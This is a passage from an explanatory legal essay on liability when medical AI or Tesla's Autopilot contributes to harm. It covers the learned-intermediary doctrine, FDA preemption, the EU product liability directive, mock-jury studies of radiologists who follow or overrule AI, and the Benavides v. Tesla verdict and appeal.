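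The protection also requires a doctor to exercise judgement. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a nurse at a Texas public clinic gave an eight-month-old girl an oral polio vaccine, and the girl developed polio. No doctor had considered whether she should have the vaccine. The federal appeal court held that Wyeth had reason to know that clinics gave out its vaccine without a doctor's assessment, so it had to make sure that a warning reached the girl's parents.

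Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, apply the doctrine to two uses of AI. In the first, the AI advises a clinician, for example by flagging drug interactions in a patient's record. The clinician judges the advice before it reaches the patient, so the doctrine may still protect the developer. In the second, a chatbot advises the patient directly. No clinician reviews the advice, so the reason for protecting the developer no longer applies.

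The second use is already common. Etkin and Joralemon cite a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults, in which 21.5 per cent had used ChatGPT for health information. Nearly a third of those users had changed their medication because of what they read. In another study, ChatGPT found no problem with combining the Covid drug Paxlovid and verapamil, a blood pressure drug, although the combination can lower blood pressure dangerously. Because that study is also from 2024, its error rates are weak evidence of how current models perform.

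The law on what developers owe these patients is unsettled. Product liability may apply, but American courts have not fully decided whether AI software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court allowed a design claim to proceed on the basis that a chatbot could be a product. The case settled before an appeals court reviewed that ruling. Etkin and Joralemon think the more urgent question for doctors is whether ordinary malpractice law will require them to ask patients about advice from chatbots.

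The doctrine is harder to defend in the first use than it looks. A doctor who reads that a drug damages the liver in one patient in 1,000 can order liver tests, but a warning that an AI system "may make errors" gives the doctor no comparable step to take. *Beyond Automation* (2026), an article on responsibility in medical AI, similarly argues that the comparison with drugs becomes strained when an individual clinician cannot realistically verify the system's behaviour.

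*Reyes* suggests a way to tell whether a doctor is a real intermediary, although courts have yet to adopt it for AI. The doctor is one if the developer provides what the oncologist had. If the developer knows that doctors approve the output without being able to assess it, those doctors are closer to the clinic nurse handing out vaccine. Warning the patient would then be a poor remedy, since the patient is even less able to assess the software. The better claim would be that the developer designed or tested the software badly.

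### When federal approval blocks the claim

American law may prevent the patient from bringing that claim too. In 1996 a Medtronic balloon catheter burst inside Charles Riegel while his doctor was opening a blocked artery, and he needed emergency bypass surgery. The label advised against using the catheter in arteries like his, and the doctor had inflated it beyond the stated limit. Riegel and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law over the catheter's design and labelling, among other things.

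The catheter in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) had premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, in which the maker has to give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application. A 1976 statute bars states from imposing requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. The Supreme Court held 8–1 that the statute barred the Riegels' claims, because premarket approval had set the federal requirements for the catheter and a jury that found the design negligent would in effect be adding a state requirement.

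Justice Scalia, writing for the Court, reasoned that a jury sees the patient a design injured but not the patients it helped, while the FDA weighs both. Justice Ginsburg replied in dissent that Congress had passed the statute to protect patients from unsafe devices and probably did not mean to take away their means of compensation. Her objection is especially strong for AI, because a fault that affects one group of patients may emerge only after approval. Patients can still sue under state law if the maker violated the federal requirements themselves, for instance by departing from the approved design.

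Most devices reach the market by an easier route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a case about a failed pacemaker, the Supreme Court noted that this review took an average of 20 hours. The Court held that the review did not block a claim of negligent design, because it concerned equivalence rather than safety. Most AI-enabled devices have come through 510(k), so their makers generally cannot rely on *Riegel*.

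| Status of the software | What the FDA has reviewed | Can a patient sue the maker under state law? |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all four criteria | Nothing | Yes, since there is no device approval to block the claim |
| Cleared through 510(k) | Whether it is equivalent to an existing device | Generally yes |
| Has premarket approval | Whether it is safe and effective | Generally only for a breach of federal requirements |

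The arrangement makes some sense, because the patient loses the right to sue only where a regulator has examined the device closely. But an injured patient's chance of compensation can also depend on the maker's route to market. The maker of unregulated software has no federal approval to rely on, but it can argue that the doctor was supposed to review the advice. The patient may then have to show that no doctor could have reviewed it.

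### The European Union's presumptions

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) deals with the same difficulty by changing what the patient has to prove. Liability is strict, as in Britain. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

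The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but gets help with each difficult step. Consider a woman whose doctor followed a program's advice to order only routine follow-up, and whose cancer came to light a year later:

1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the program's recommendation and an expert's opinion that another scan would have found the tumour.
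2. The court orders the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as its validation records. It can protect trade secrets and require the maker to present the material in an understandable form.
3. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the program was defective. The same presumption applies if she shows an obvious malfunction, or a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm.
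4. If the maker complies but the case is still excessively difficult to prove, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The court then presumes it.
5. The maker can produce evidence to rebut any of these presumptions.

The European Union's introductory recitals give machine learning as an example of technical complexity that can make proof excessively difficult. A claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works, or even how its characteristics make the case hard to prove.

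She still needs more evidence than one wrong answer, because a good program also misses some cancers. Suppose the maker advertised two missed cancers per 1,000 reassuring results, but its records show six per 1,000 among women who, like her, have dense breasts. A program that performed as advertised would have caught four of those six, so there is about a two in three chance that the defect caused her harm. If the records showed three per 1,000, the chance would be only one in three. The directive does not define "likely", so national courts will have to decide how high the chance must be.

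The maker can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, so the defence does not help a maker that never looked. In this example, separate results for women with dense breasts would have revealed the defect. Member states may withdraw the defence for certain kinds of product.

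American claimants can also obtain an opponent's documents, sometimes more broadly than European ones. The two systems differ more in how they treat approval and the doctor's role. The directive has no equivalent of *Riegel*, and a maker can use legal requirements as a defence only if complying with them caused the defect. A doctor's mistake also doesn't reduce what the maker owes the patient if the product was defective too, so a maker that sold software with a hidden fault could not defend itself against the patient's claim by arguing that the doctor should have noticed it.

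The directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as the money that sub-postmasters paid to cover false shortfalls. Its disclosure rules apply only between the parties, so if the hospital is not a party and it alone holds the record of what the program displayed, the patient needs some other rule to get it.

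The new law applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. Older software can still come under the new law if an update or continued learning substantially modifies it, because the law then treats it as a new product from the date of the modification.

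## Radiologists who follow or overrule an AI reading

A patient harmed after a doctor used AI can sue both the doctor and the software's maker. The doctor may have followed bad advice or overruled good advice, and the law may treat those mistakes differently. Radiology is a good place to study this problem because radiologists already use AI widely and can check its answer against the image.

### One scan, eight outcomes

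Suppose a chest scan shows a small spot on a patient's lung, which could be a harmless scar or an early cancer. Suppose also that the usual practice is to scan again in a year. The alternative is an immediate biopsy, which takes a sample with a needle and may collapse the lung. An AI system recommends one of the two, rightly or wrongly, and the doctor follows or rejects its advice.

That makes eight combinations. In four of them the patient gets the right care and has nothing to sue over. The other four end in harm:

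| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Harm | Likely result under traditional malpractice law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait a year, which is usual but wrong here | Follows it | A cancer grows for a year | No fault |
| Wait a year, which is usual and right | Rejects it | A needless biopsy collapses a lung | Fault |
| Biopsy now, which is unusual but right here | Rejects it | A cancer grows for a year | No fault |
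| Biopsy now, which is unusual and wrong | Follows it | A needless biopsy collapses a lung | Fault |

In each row, the result depends on whether the doctor kept to usual practice, and the AI's advice makes no difference. A doctor who mainly wants to avoid liability would therefore use AI only to confirm what they were going to do anyway. They would ignore its unusual advice, which could improve care the most.

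The last two results could change. If competent doctors start acting on AI advice to biopsy early, that becomes accepted practice, and a doctor who follows such advice gains some protection even when the advice is wrong. A doctor who rejects it will probably stay protected for a while longer, because many American courts, much like *Bolam* in England, excuse a doctor who follows a respectable minority of the profession, even if that minority's practice is outdated.

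This analysis suits decisions about what to do next better than it suits the reading of the scan. No school of medical thought favours overlooking a visible tumour, so a radiologist who misses one cannot defend the miss by pointing to usual practice. A court would ask whether a competent radiologist would have seen it. If the AI had marked the spot, the court would probably also ask whether a competent radiologist would have looked there again. The mark is a red flag, so a radiologist who dismisses it needs a reason.

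### A heart screening in Alabama

No court appears to have directly decided any of these outcomes for AI. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reports that experts say there are few established precedents in fields like radiology. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* likewise finds little case law on who owes a duty, what caused the harm or how to divide liability.

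The nearest case concerns simpler software. In August 2015, Josh Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic ran a screening programme licensed from HeartWise. Clinic staff took measurements, including some from an ultrasound of his heart, and HeartWise entered them into software that labelled each result "normal" or "abnormal". The software labelled the ultrasound measurements normal, and by his mother's account a nurse practitioner told him in substance that he had a clean bill of health. He died less than three weeks later of an inherited heart condition. According to the judgment in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (Justia), one of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film itself before his death.

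In 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors only because nobody had properly put them before the trial judge who dismissed them. It did not decide whether the doctors had been careless to rely on the word "normal". The negligence claim against the developer, HeartWise, failed. Hogan Lovells explain that the licence left the clinic responsible for interpreting scans and making diagnoses, so HeartWise owed no duty on those points. A fraud claim against HeartWise survived because there was substantial evidence that Sampson had reasonably relied on what the company said about its programme.

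A developer can thus assign interpretation to doctors by contract, even if no doctor then interprets anything. But Sampson's case offers little guidance on a radiologist who disagrees with an AI system, because nobody in it disagreed with the software.

### The 2024 restatement

American courts have traditionally judged doctors by the customary methods of their branch of the profession. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law. A restatement sets out what the institute considers the best statement of the law, but it is not binding until a court adopts it.

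The new text "shifts away from the traditional reliance on customary practice" towards reasonable care (Aaron, Robertson and colleagues, *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, 2025). Section 5 defines reasonable care as the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" (quoted in Healthcare Perspectives Blog, *A new standard of care for medical liability*, 2025). According to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, custom still informs that standard but does not determine it. Danford reports that juries can sometimes override a customary practice that falls short of contemporary standards (*New legal standard redefines medical negligence*, 2025).

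This moves American medicine closer to *The T.J. Hooper*, although the opinion of competent doctors still counts for more than the tug owners' did. The change matters most for a doctor who rejects an AI's correct advice to do a biopsy. Under the custom test, that doctor wins by showing that most colleagues would also have waited. Under the restatement, the patient can argue that waiting was no longer competent once a well-tested system had identified the cancer risk. A doctor who follows good but unusual advice also has a better defence, since departing from custom is not in itself a breach.

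### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

Most malpractice claims settle privately, and those that reach court take years. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to judge invented cases. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues recruited 1,334 American adults for the main experiment on radiologists, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025.

In one of the two cases, a patient arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. Most strokes come from a clot, which a drug called t-PA can dissolve, but the drug is dangerous if the brain is bleeding. A radiologist checks the scan and wrongly reports no bleeding. The patient gets the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage. In the other case, a radiologist misses a lung cancer and the patient dies.

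The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of the story. One did not mention AI. In the others an AI system either found the abnormality or missed it, and some participants also learned how often the system made mistakes. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* and Bettelheim give these results for the brain bleed:

| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
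|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50.0% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About a third |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the cancer case, 78.7 per cent sided with the patient when the AI had found the tumour.

The radiologist thus fared about 17 percentage points worse after disagreeing with a correct AI than with no AI, and only about six points better after agreeing with a mistaken one. The six-point difference could easily be chance, since each group would have had only about 267 people even if every participant had judged this case.

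Participants who learned the AI's error rate were less inclined to blame the radiologist. To see why, suppose an AI system reads 10,000 emergency scans, of which 500 show a bleed. It raises 1,000 alarms, of which 450 are correct, and misses the other 50 bleeds. More than half its alarms are false, so a radiologist who dismisses one is not obviously reckless. But a patient sues over a dismissed alarm only if the AI was right, and a juror who sees only that case may assume the AI is usually right.

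Bernstein thinks people treat AI as magic until someone tells them it makes mistakes. That explanation fits the case where the radiologist contradicts the AI, but it fits less well where both missed the bleed and blame fell from half to a third. In the invented figures, only one all-clear in 180 is wrong, and a juror who hears this might conclude that any bleed the AI misses must be very hard to see.

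### Reading the scan twice

A follow-up study used the same brain bleed, which an AI system correctly flagged. The 282 participants each read one of two versions. In the first, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the second, the radiologist looked at the scan without the AI, then again with the AI's result, and still saw no bleed.

After the single read, about 75 per cent of participants (106 of 142) found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53 per cent (74 of 140) after the double read (*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*). A gap this large would rarely arise by chance.

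The double reader did an extra reading and, unlike the single reader, formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. Participants may have given credit for the extra effort, the independent opinion or both. The experiment cannot separate these, but a hospital would want to know which mattered, since the extra reading takes time.

### When the advice departs from usual care

Other experiments test a situation closer to the lung biopsy example. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice. The patient was harmed in every case. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where judges rely heavily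 on court-appointed medical experts.

The patient, Ella, has ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommends either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, the doctor accepts or rejects it, and she gets worse. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The average ratings were:

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US public | German public | German doctors |
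|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups rated a doctor lowest for rejecting standard advice, which agrees with the traditional legal analysis. When the advice was nonstandard, the law would traditionally favour the doctor who rejected it and gave the usual dose, but participants rated accepting and rejecting it about the same. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that fear of liability need not stop doctors from using AI for personalised treatment.

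Their formal equivalence test was rather loose. Among Americans, it could only rule out gaps of roughly 0.8 points or more, which is larger than the 0.71-point gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice. However, the American data also suggest that any advantage for accepting nonstandard advice is unlikely to exceed about 0.4 points. The researchers collected the answers in 2023 and 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

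### From a vignette to a real jury

Because the researchers assigned the stories at random, the differences between groups are good evidence that a detail such as the AI's alarm changes how people assign blame. The percentages are much weaker evidence of how a real jury would decide. A real jury would see the scan, hear experts from each side explain how visible the bleed was, take instructions from a judge and deliberate. An initial split of nine to three against the radiologist could change during that process.

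In a real trial, lawyers would also fight over what the jury learns about the AI. The radiologist's lawyer would try to introduce the AI's error rates as evidence, so the versions that disclosed them may be the fairest comparison. The patient's lawyer would need proof of what the AI had found. *Radiologist burnout*, an article on the pressures radiologists face, reports that some institutions keep AI findings permanently with the images, which could provide that proof.

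Vignette results may still predict how claims settle, because insurers and lawyers negotiate based on what they think a jury would do. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the follow-up, says such results are vital for a hospital deciding whether to settle. The results can also change the behavior of radiologists who believe them, whether or not real juries agree.

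### Does a more accurate AI create a duty to defer?

If an AI system makes fewer mistakes than doctors do, it may seem careless to overrule it. Amelie Berz, a lawyer at Oxford, argues that English negligence law does not support that conclusion. In outline, Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, reasons as follows:

1. Negligence depends on what a doctor could reasonably know and do, so choosing an option with a worse average result is not automatically a breach.
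2. To judge the AI's advice, a doctor needs to know how often it errs on patients like this one. Published results may come from very different patients.
3. The doctor also needs to know whether the AI is better than this particular doctor. Beating the average doctor does not establish that.
4. A better average can hide worse results for a minority, such as people with a rare condition.
5. A duty to follow the advice can therefore arise only if a regulator has approved the tool, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it for that use, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it gave its answer.

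When all the conditions in the last step hold, a doctor who departs from the advice has to justify doing so. Evidence that the patient falls outside the tool's intended range could be enough, but unease about AI would not. Endorsement does not excuse blind reliance either. In Berz's example, an AI tool fails to flag a brain tumour and the doctor orders no further tests. The doctor is probably safe from liability if NICE has recommended the tool, but not if the tool was designed for other patients or its reading contradicted the clinical signs.

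Two large studies from 2026 raise some doubt about this argument. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening and raised no more false alarms than pairs of radiologists without it, who found 73.8 per cent. Cancers that emerged between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, though this difference was not statistically significant.

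The trial largely answers the complaint that nobody knows how such tools perform on real patients, at least for screening programmes like Sweden's. It gives those programmes a strong reason to adopt AI, and a programme that refuses may eventually have to defend its refusal. But the trial compared two ways of organising radiologists' work, and the radiologists who got the better results were free to disagree with the software. The results therefore don't show that a radiologist should defer to the software when they disagree about one woman's scan.

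*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) compared an AI system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians more directly. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 per cent of the time, while the physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36 per cent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

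On those averages, a physician who routinely overruled this system would do worse than one who deferred to it. Out of 100 emergency cases, the AI gets 80 right and the physician 47, so both must be right in at least 27. If both are right in exactly 27, the AI alone is right in 53 and the physician alone in 20. The AI is then correct in 53 of the 73 cases where only one of them is, or about 73 per cent, and a greater overlap raises that share.

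The calculation changes with a better doctor. If a specialist is right in 75 of the same 100 cases, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, the specialist alone would be right in 15 cases and the AI alone in 20. The AI would be right in 57 per cent of these disagreements, and a specialist who had examined the patient might reasonably trust their own judgement. This supports Berz's point about the individual doctor. Simulated cases also leave out much of what a doctor learns at the bedside.

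A doctor does not need an exact comparison, though, to know that a disagreement is a serious warning when the gap is as large as Microsoft's. Berz's requirement of an explanation is also hard to defend as absolute, because good validation can sometimes replace an explanation, as it can for expert evidence. If a trial in similar patients showed that a system was far more accurate than radiologists, a radiologist who ignored it because it gave no reasons would struggle to provide the logical defence that *Bolitho* requires.

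A duty to respond to the disagreement would fit the evidence better than a duty to defer. The radiologist would look again, check whether the patient differs from those in the trials, and ask a colleague if doubt remains and the stakes are high. Berz accepts much of this, suggesting that a reasonable clinician may have to engage with a validated system's confident advice, and that serious conflicts could go automatically to human review. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) advises clinicians who use chatbots to record how they applied the output to the patient and why they agreed with it. A radiologist who overrules an AI system has at least as much reason to keep a record.

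### Why agreement is safer for the doctor

The mock-jury results suggest that the law gives radiologists a reason not to overrule an AI. If a radiologist sees nothing on a scan that the AI has flagged and overrules it, nobody notices if the radiologist is right, but if the radiologist is wrong, a patient has brain damage and the record shows that the AI caught what the doctor missed. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," says Grayson Baird, who worked on both brain-bleed experiments, as quoted by Penn State.

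Accepting a false alarm has little consequence for the radiologist but can do the patient considerable harm. Someone wrongly suspected of having lung cancer may face more scans, a biopsy and weeks of worry. In the stroke case the harm could be worse, because a patient with a clot might not get t-PA if the radiologist accepts a false report of a bleed.

Radiologists are under less pressure to agree with the AI when it clears a scan but they see something suspicious, because ordering another test is the legally safe choice. The danger is that they don't look closely enough to see anything. Jurors were somewhat more forgiving of a missed bleed when the AI had missed it too, especially once they knew its error rate, so a quick look at a cleared scan carries less legal risk.

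Both effects weaken the second opinion. In the invented set of 10,000 scans, the AI missed 50 bleeds and raised 550 false alarms. Suppose a radiologist who reads every scan independently would catch 40 of those bleeds and dismiss 500 of the false alarms. A radiologist who skims the cleared scans and rarely contradicts an alarm might catch 20 and dismiss 100. The hospital still has two opinions on each scan, but 20 more patients have an undetected bleed and 400 more are wrongly diagnosed with one.

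Deferring more to the AI's alarms would help some patients, because even a careful radiologist sometimes dismisses a real bleed. The best amount of deference depends on how often the radiologist and the AI err and how much each error harms the patient, and a radiologist's fear of a lawsuit does not reliably reflect either.

Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer would help, since it preserves an independent opinion and seems to make jurors more lenient. But it also takes time that AI is supposed to save. In January 2026, ecancer reported that interim results from the Swedish trial showed a 44 per cent cut in radiologists' reading workload. Hospitals that buy AI for that saving may not want to use it for extra readings.

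*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) called for laws to shield physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. The AMA wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be liable for errors if they require doctors to use a particular product. It argues that doctors should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when much of the technology's development and deployment is outside their control, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026).

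That is a fair complaint where a doctor cannot check the information the AI used, such as an outdated diagnosis in the patient's record. But liability protection only for doctors who follow the AI would make disagreeing with it even riskier by comparison, so the protection would also have to cover doctors who overrule the AI for sound, recorded reasons. The AMA's request that developers disclose performance data would help those doctors more, because mock jurors blamed radiologists less once they knew how often the AI was wrong.

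## Tesla's Autopilot and the driver who was meant to supervise it

Like a radiologist who looks at a scan before overruling an AI system, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot has to check a machine's work. But the driver has to do it continuously, for hours, while the machine is nearly always right. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami had to decide who was responsible when a driver stopped checking.

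### The crash on Card Sound Road

George McGee bought a 2019 Model S partly to help with the 100-mile drive from Boca Raton, Florida, to his home in Key Largo. On the night of 25 April 2019, he was using Autopilot a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, an undivided two-lane road with little lighting. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour away from highways, so he pressed the accelerator to reach 62. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was on the phone to American Airlines about a flight when he dropped the phone and bent down to get it.

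The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car went straight through and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the facts of the crash that both sides agreed on. McGee would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about eleven seconds at his speed. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. About 1.65 seconds and 150 feet before impact, Autopilot shut itself off and showed a visual alert.

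### What Autopilot could do, and where

Autopilot combined cruise control that kept a safe distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. Engineers class this as Level 2 automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. The car also had a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Tesla said it had designed for a vehicle travelling ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked one. The two sides disputed whether McGee had disabled the emergency braking by pressing the accelerator.

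Tesla told drivers in the owner's manual to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, and only with full attention, but the software let McGee activate it on Card Sound Road. According to the plaintiffs' experts, Cadillac already sold a similar system, Super Cruise, that worked only on the roads it was meant for.

Tesla judged a driver's attention mainly by sensing force on the steering wheel. A driver who ignored repeated warnings got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive, but putting the car in park and then back in drive restored it. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on his final drive. Tesla recorded these red flags, which concerned the supervisor rather than the machine, but did not retrain him or significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

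A system that works well can make this problem worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unaided driver misses one hazard in 10,000, and that Autopilot handles 99 per cent of hazards and leaves the rest to the driver. If the driver stays as alert as before, only one hazard in a million gets past both of them. If the driver comes to trust the system and looks away a tenth of the time, about one in 1,000 gets past both, ten times as many as without Autopilot. On these figures, Autopilot improves safety only if the driver looks away less than about 1 per cent of the time.

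The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, later described a similar problem in real crashes. It found that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it by taking so much control of the car, but did too little to keep them attentive.

### What the plaintiffs had to prove

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo brought four claims, and Bloom dismissed two of them before trial. The manufacturing defect claim failed because there was no evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design. The negligent misrepresentation claim failed because Florida law requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement. McGee may have relied on what Tesla said about Autopilot, but the two people he hit had not, and Bloom did not let the plaintiffs base the claim on his reliance.

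That left the claims of defective design and failure to warn. Florida has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or misused in a foreseeable way. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and not using that design made the product unreasonably dangerous. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off unsuitable roads and monitored drivers properly.

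Tesla replied that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. He had admitted that it was his job to watch for stop signs and that nothing prevented him from stopping. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that people drop phones in ordinary cars, and that other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. One of the experts, Mary Cummings, accepted that it was speculative to say McGee would have left his phone alone if he had been driving without Autopilot.

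This is Tesla's best argument, but Bloom thought a jury could still find for the plaintiffs. An injury can have several causes, and the plaintiffs needed to show only that a defect was more likely than not a substantial cause. McGee had also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes and stop for a parked car, and a driver can accept responsibility for the car while still expecting such a system to warn him of danger.

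The plaintiffs blamed Tesla's marketing for that expectation. A Tesla commercial had said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. The link to McGee is weak, because there was no evidence that he had seen the commercial and he did not think Musk's claims had affected his decision to buy. A Tesla-commissioned survey in Germany found that 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 per cent, thought the car could drive itself. Most evidently understood that it couldn't, but 7 per cent is a lot of drivers to be wrong about that.

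### Why the warnings were not enough

Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn anyone about driving without looking, because everyone knows it is dangerous. Bloom thought the relevant danger was instead relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and that a reasonable person might not have found that danger obvious after Tesla's public claims.

Messages on the car's screen told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. They didn't mention injury or death, so Bloom considered them closer to instructions than warnings. The manual did mention death, in apparently clear language, but McGee had never read it. In Florida, not reading a warning normally defeats a failure-to-warn claim. Bloom let the claim continue because Cummings said the electronic manual was hard to access, so Tesla might have been at fault for McGee not reading it.

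That seems generous to the plaintiffs. McGee also testified that he would probably have expected the car to stop even if he had read the manual. This weakens the warning claim but helps the design claim, because it suggests that only a change to the car would have protected the people in front of it.

Tesla warned McGee and left him to watch the road, much as a drug maker can warn doctors and leave them to act on the warnings. But Tesla also chose the product's name, the roads where Autopilot would switch on and how easily an inattentive driver could restart it. Those choices affected how closely drivers watched the road, so a warning to stay attentive could not by itself shift all responsibility to the driver.

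### How the jury divided the damages

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum, and the judgment against Tesla covers only its own share of their losses. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* puts the full compensatory damages at about $129 million. Working back from the exact awards, which the CarComplaints article *Benavides v. Tesla* gives, the division was:

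| | Full loss | McGee's 67% | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's estate | $59.00m | $39.53m | $19.47m |
| Angulo | $70.00m | $46.90m | $23.10m |
| Total | $129.00m | $86.43m | $42.57m |

The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. This brought Tesla's total damages to $242.57 million.

Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In car-defect cases, the maker must have shown a disregard for human life comparable to manslaughter. Bloom had let the jury consider punitive damages because federal crash investigators had recommended, after a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, that makers confine systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for. There was evidence that Tesla could have done so and chose not to. WSHB, a law firm writing from the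 defence side, thinks it was the marketing evidence that inflamed the jury.

### Tesla's appeal

On 20 February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida (No. 26-10858). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending.

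Tesla says that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause and that the company had given extensive warnings. Fortune (2025) quotes Tesla's prediction that the verdict will "chill innovation" and harm road safety.

The plaintiffs faulted the car for lacking limits on where Autopilot worked, cameras to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that none of these was industry custom in 2019 and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. It also warns that a car that brakes more readily will sometimes brake when there is no hazard and may be hit from behind.

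The point about false braking is good, but it applies only to the third feature. Blocking Autopilot on country roads, or locking out a driver for a week after three strikeouts, as one of the plaintiffs' experts proposed, would not make a car brake unexpectedly. The argument from custom is weaker. Florida judges a design by the state of the art when the maker built the product, and judging by Super Cruise, the art already included limits on where such a system would run. Reasonable care can also require more than most of an industry does, as it did with the tugs' radios.

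The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, says the verdict reflects shared responsibility and condemns Tesla's "reckless and unsafe deployment" of Autopilot, not autonomous vehicles in general, according to CBT News. Electrek reports that Tesla told the plaintiffs certain crash data did not exist, that an outside researcher recovered it, and that the trial judge sanctioned the company for wilful violations in October 2025. As with Horizon, the company accused of supplying a faulty system also controlled the records that could show the fault.

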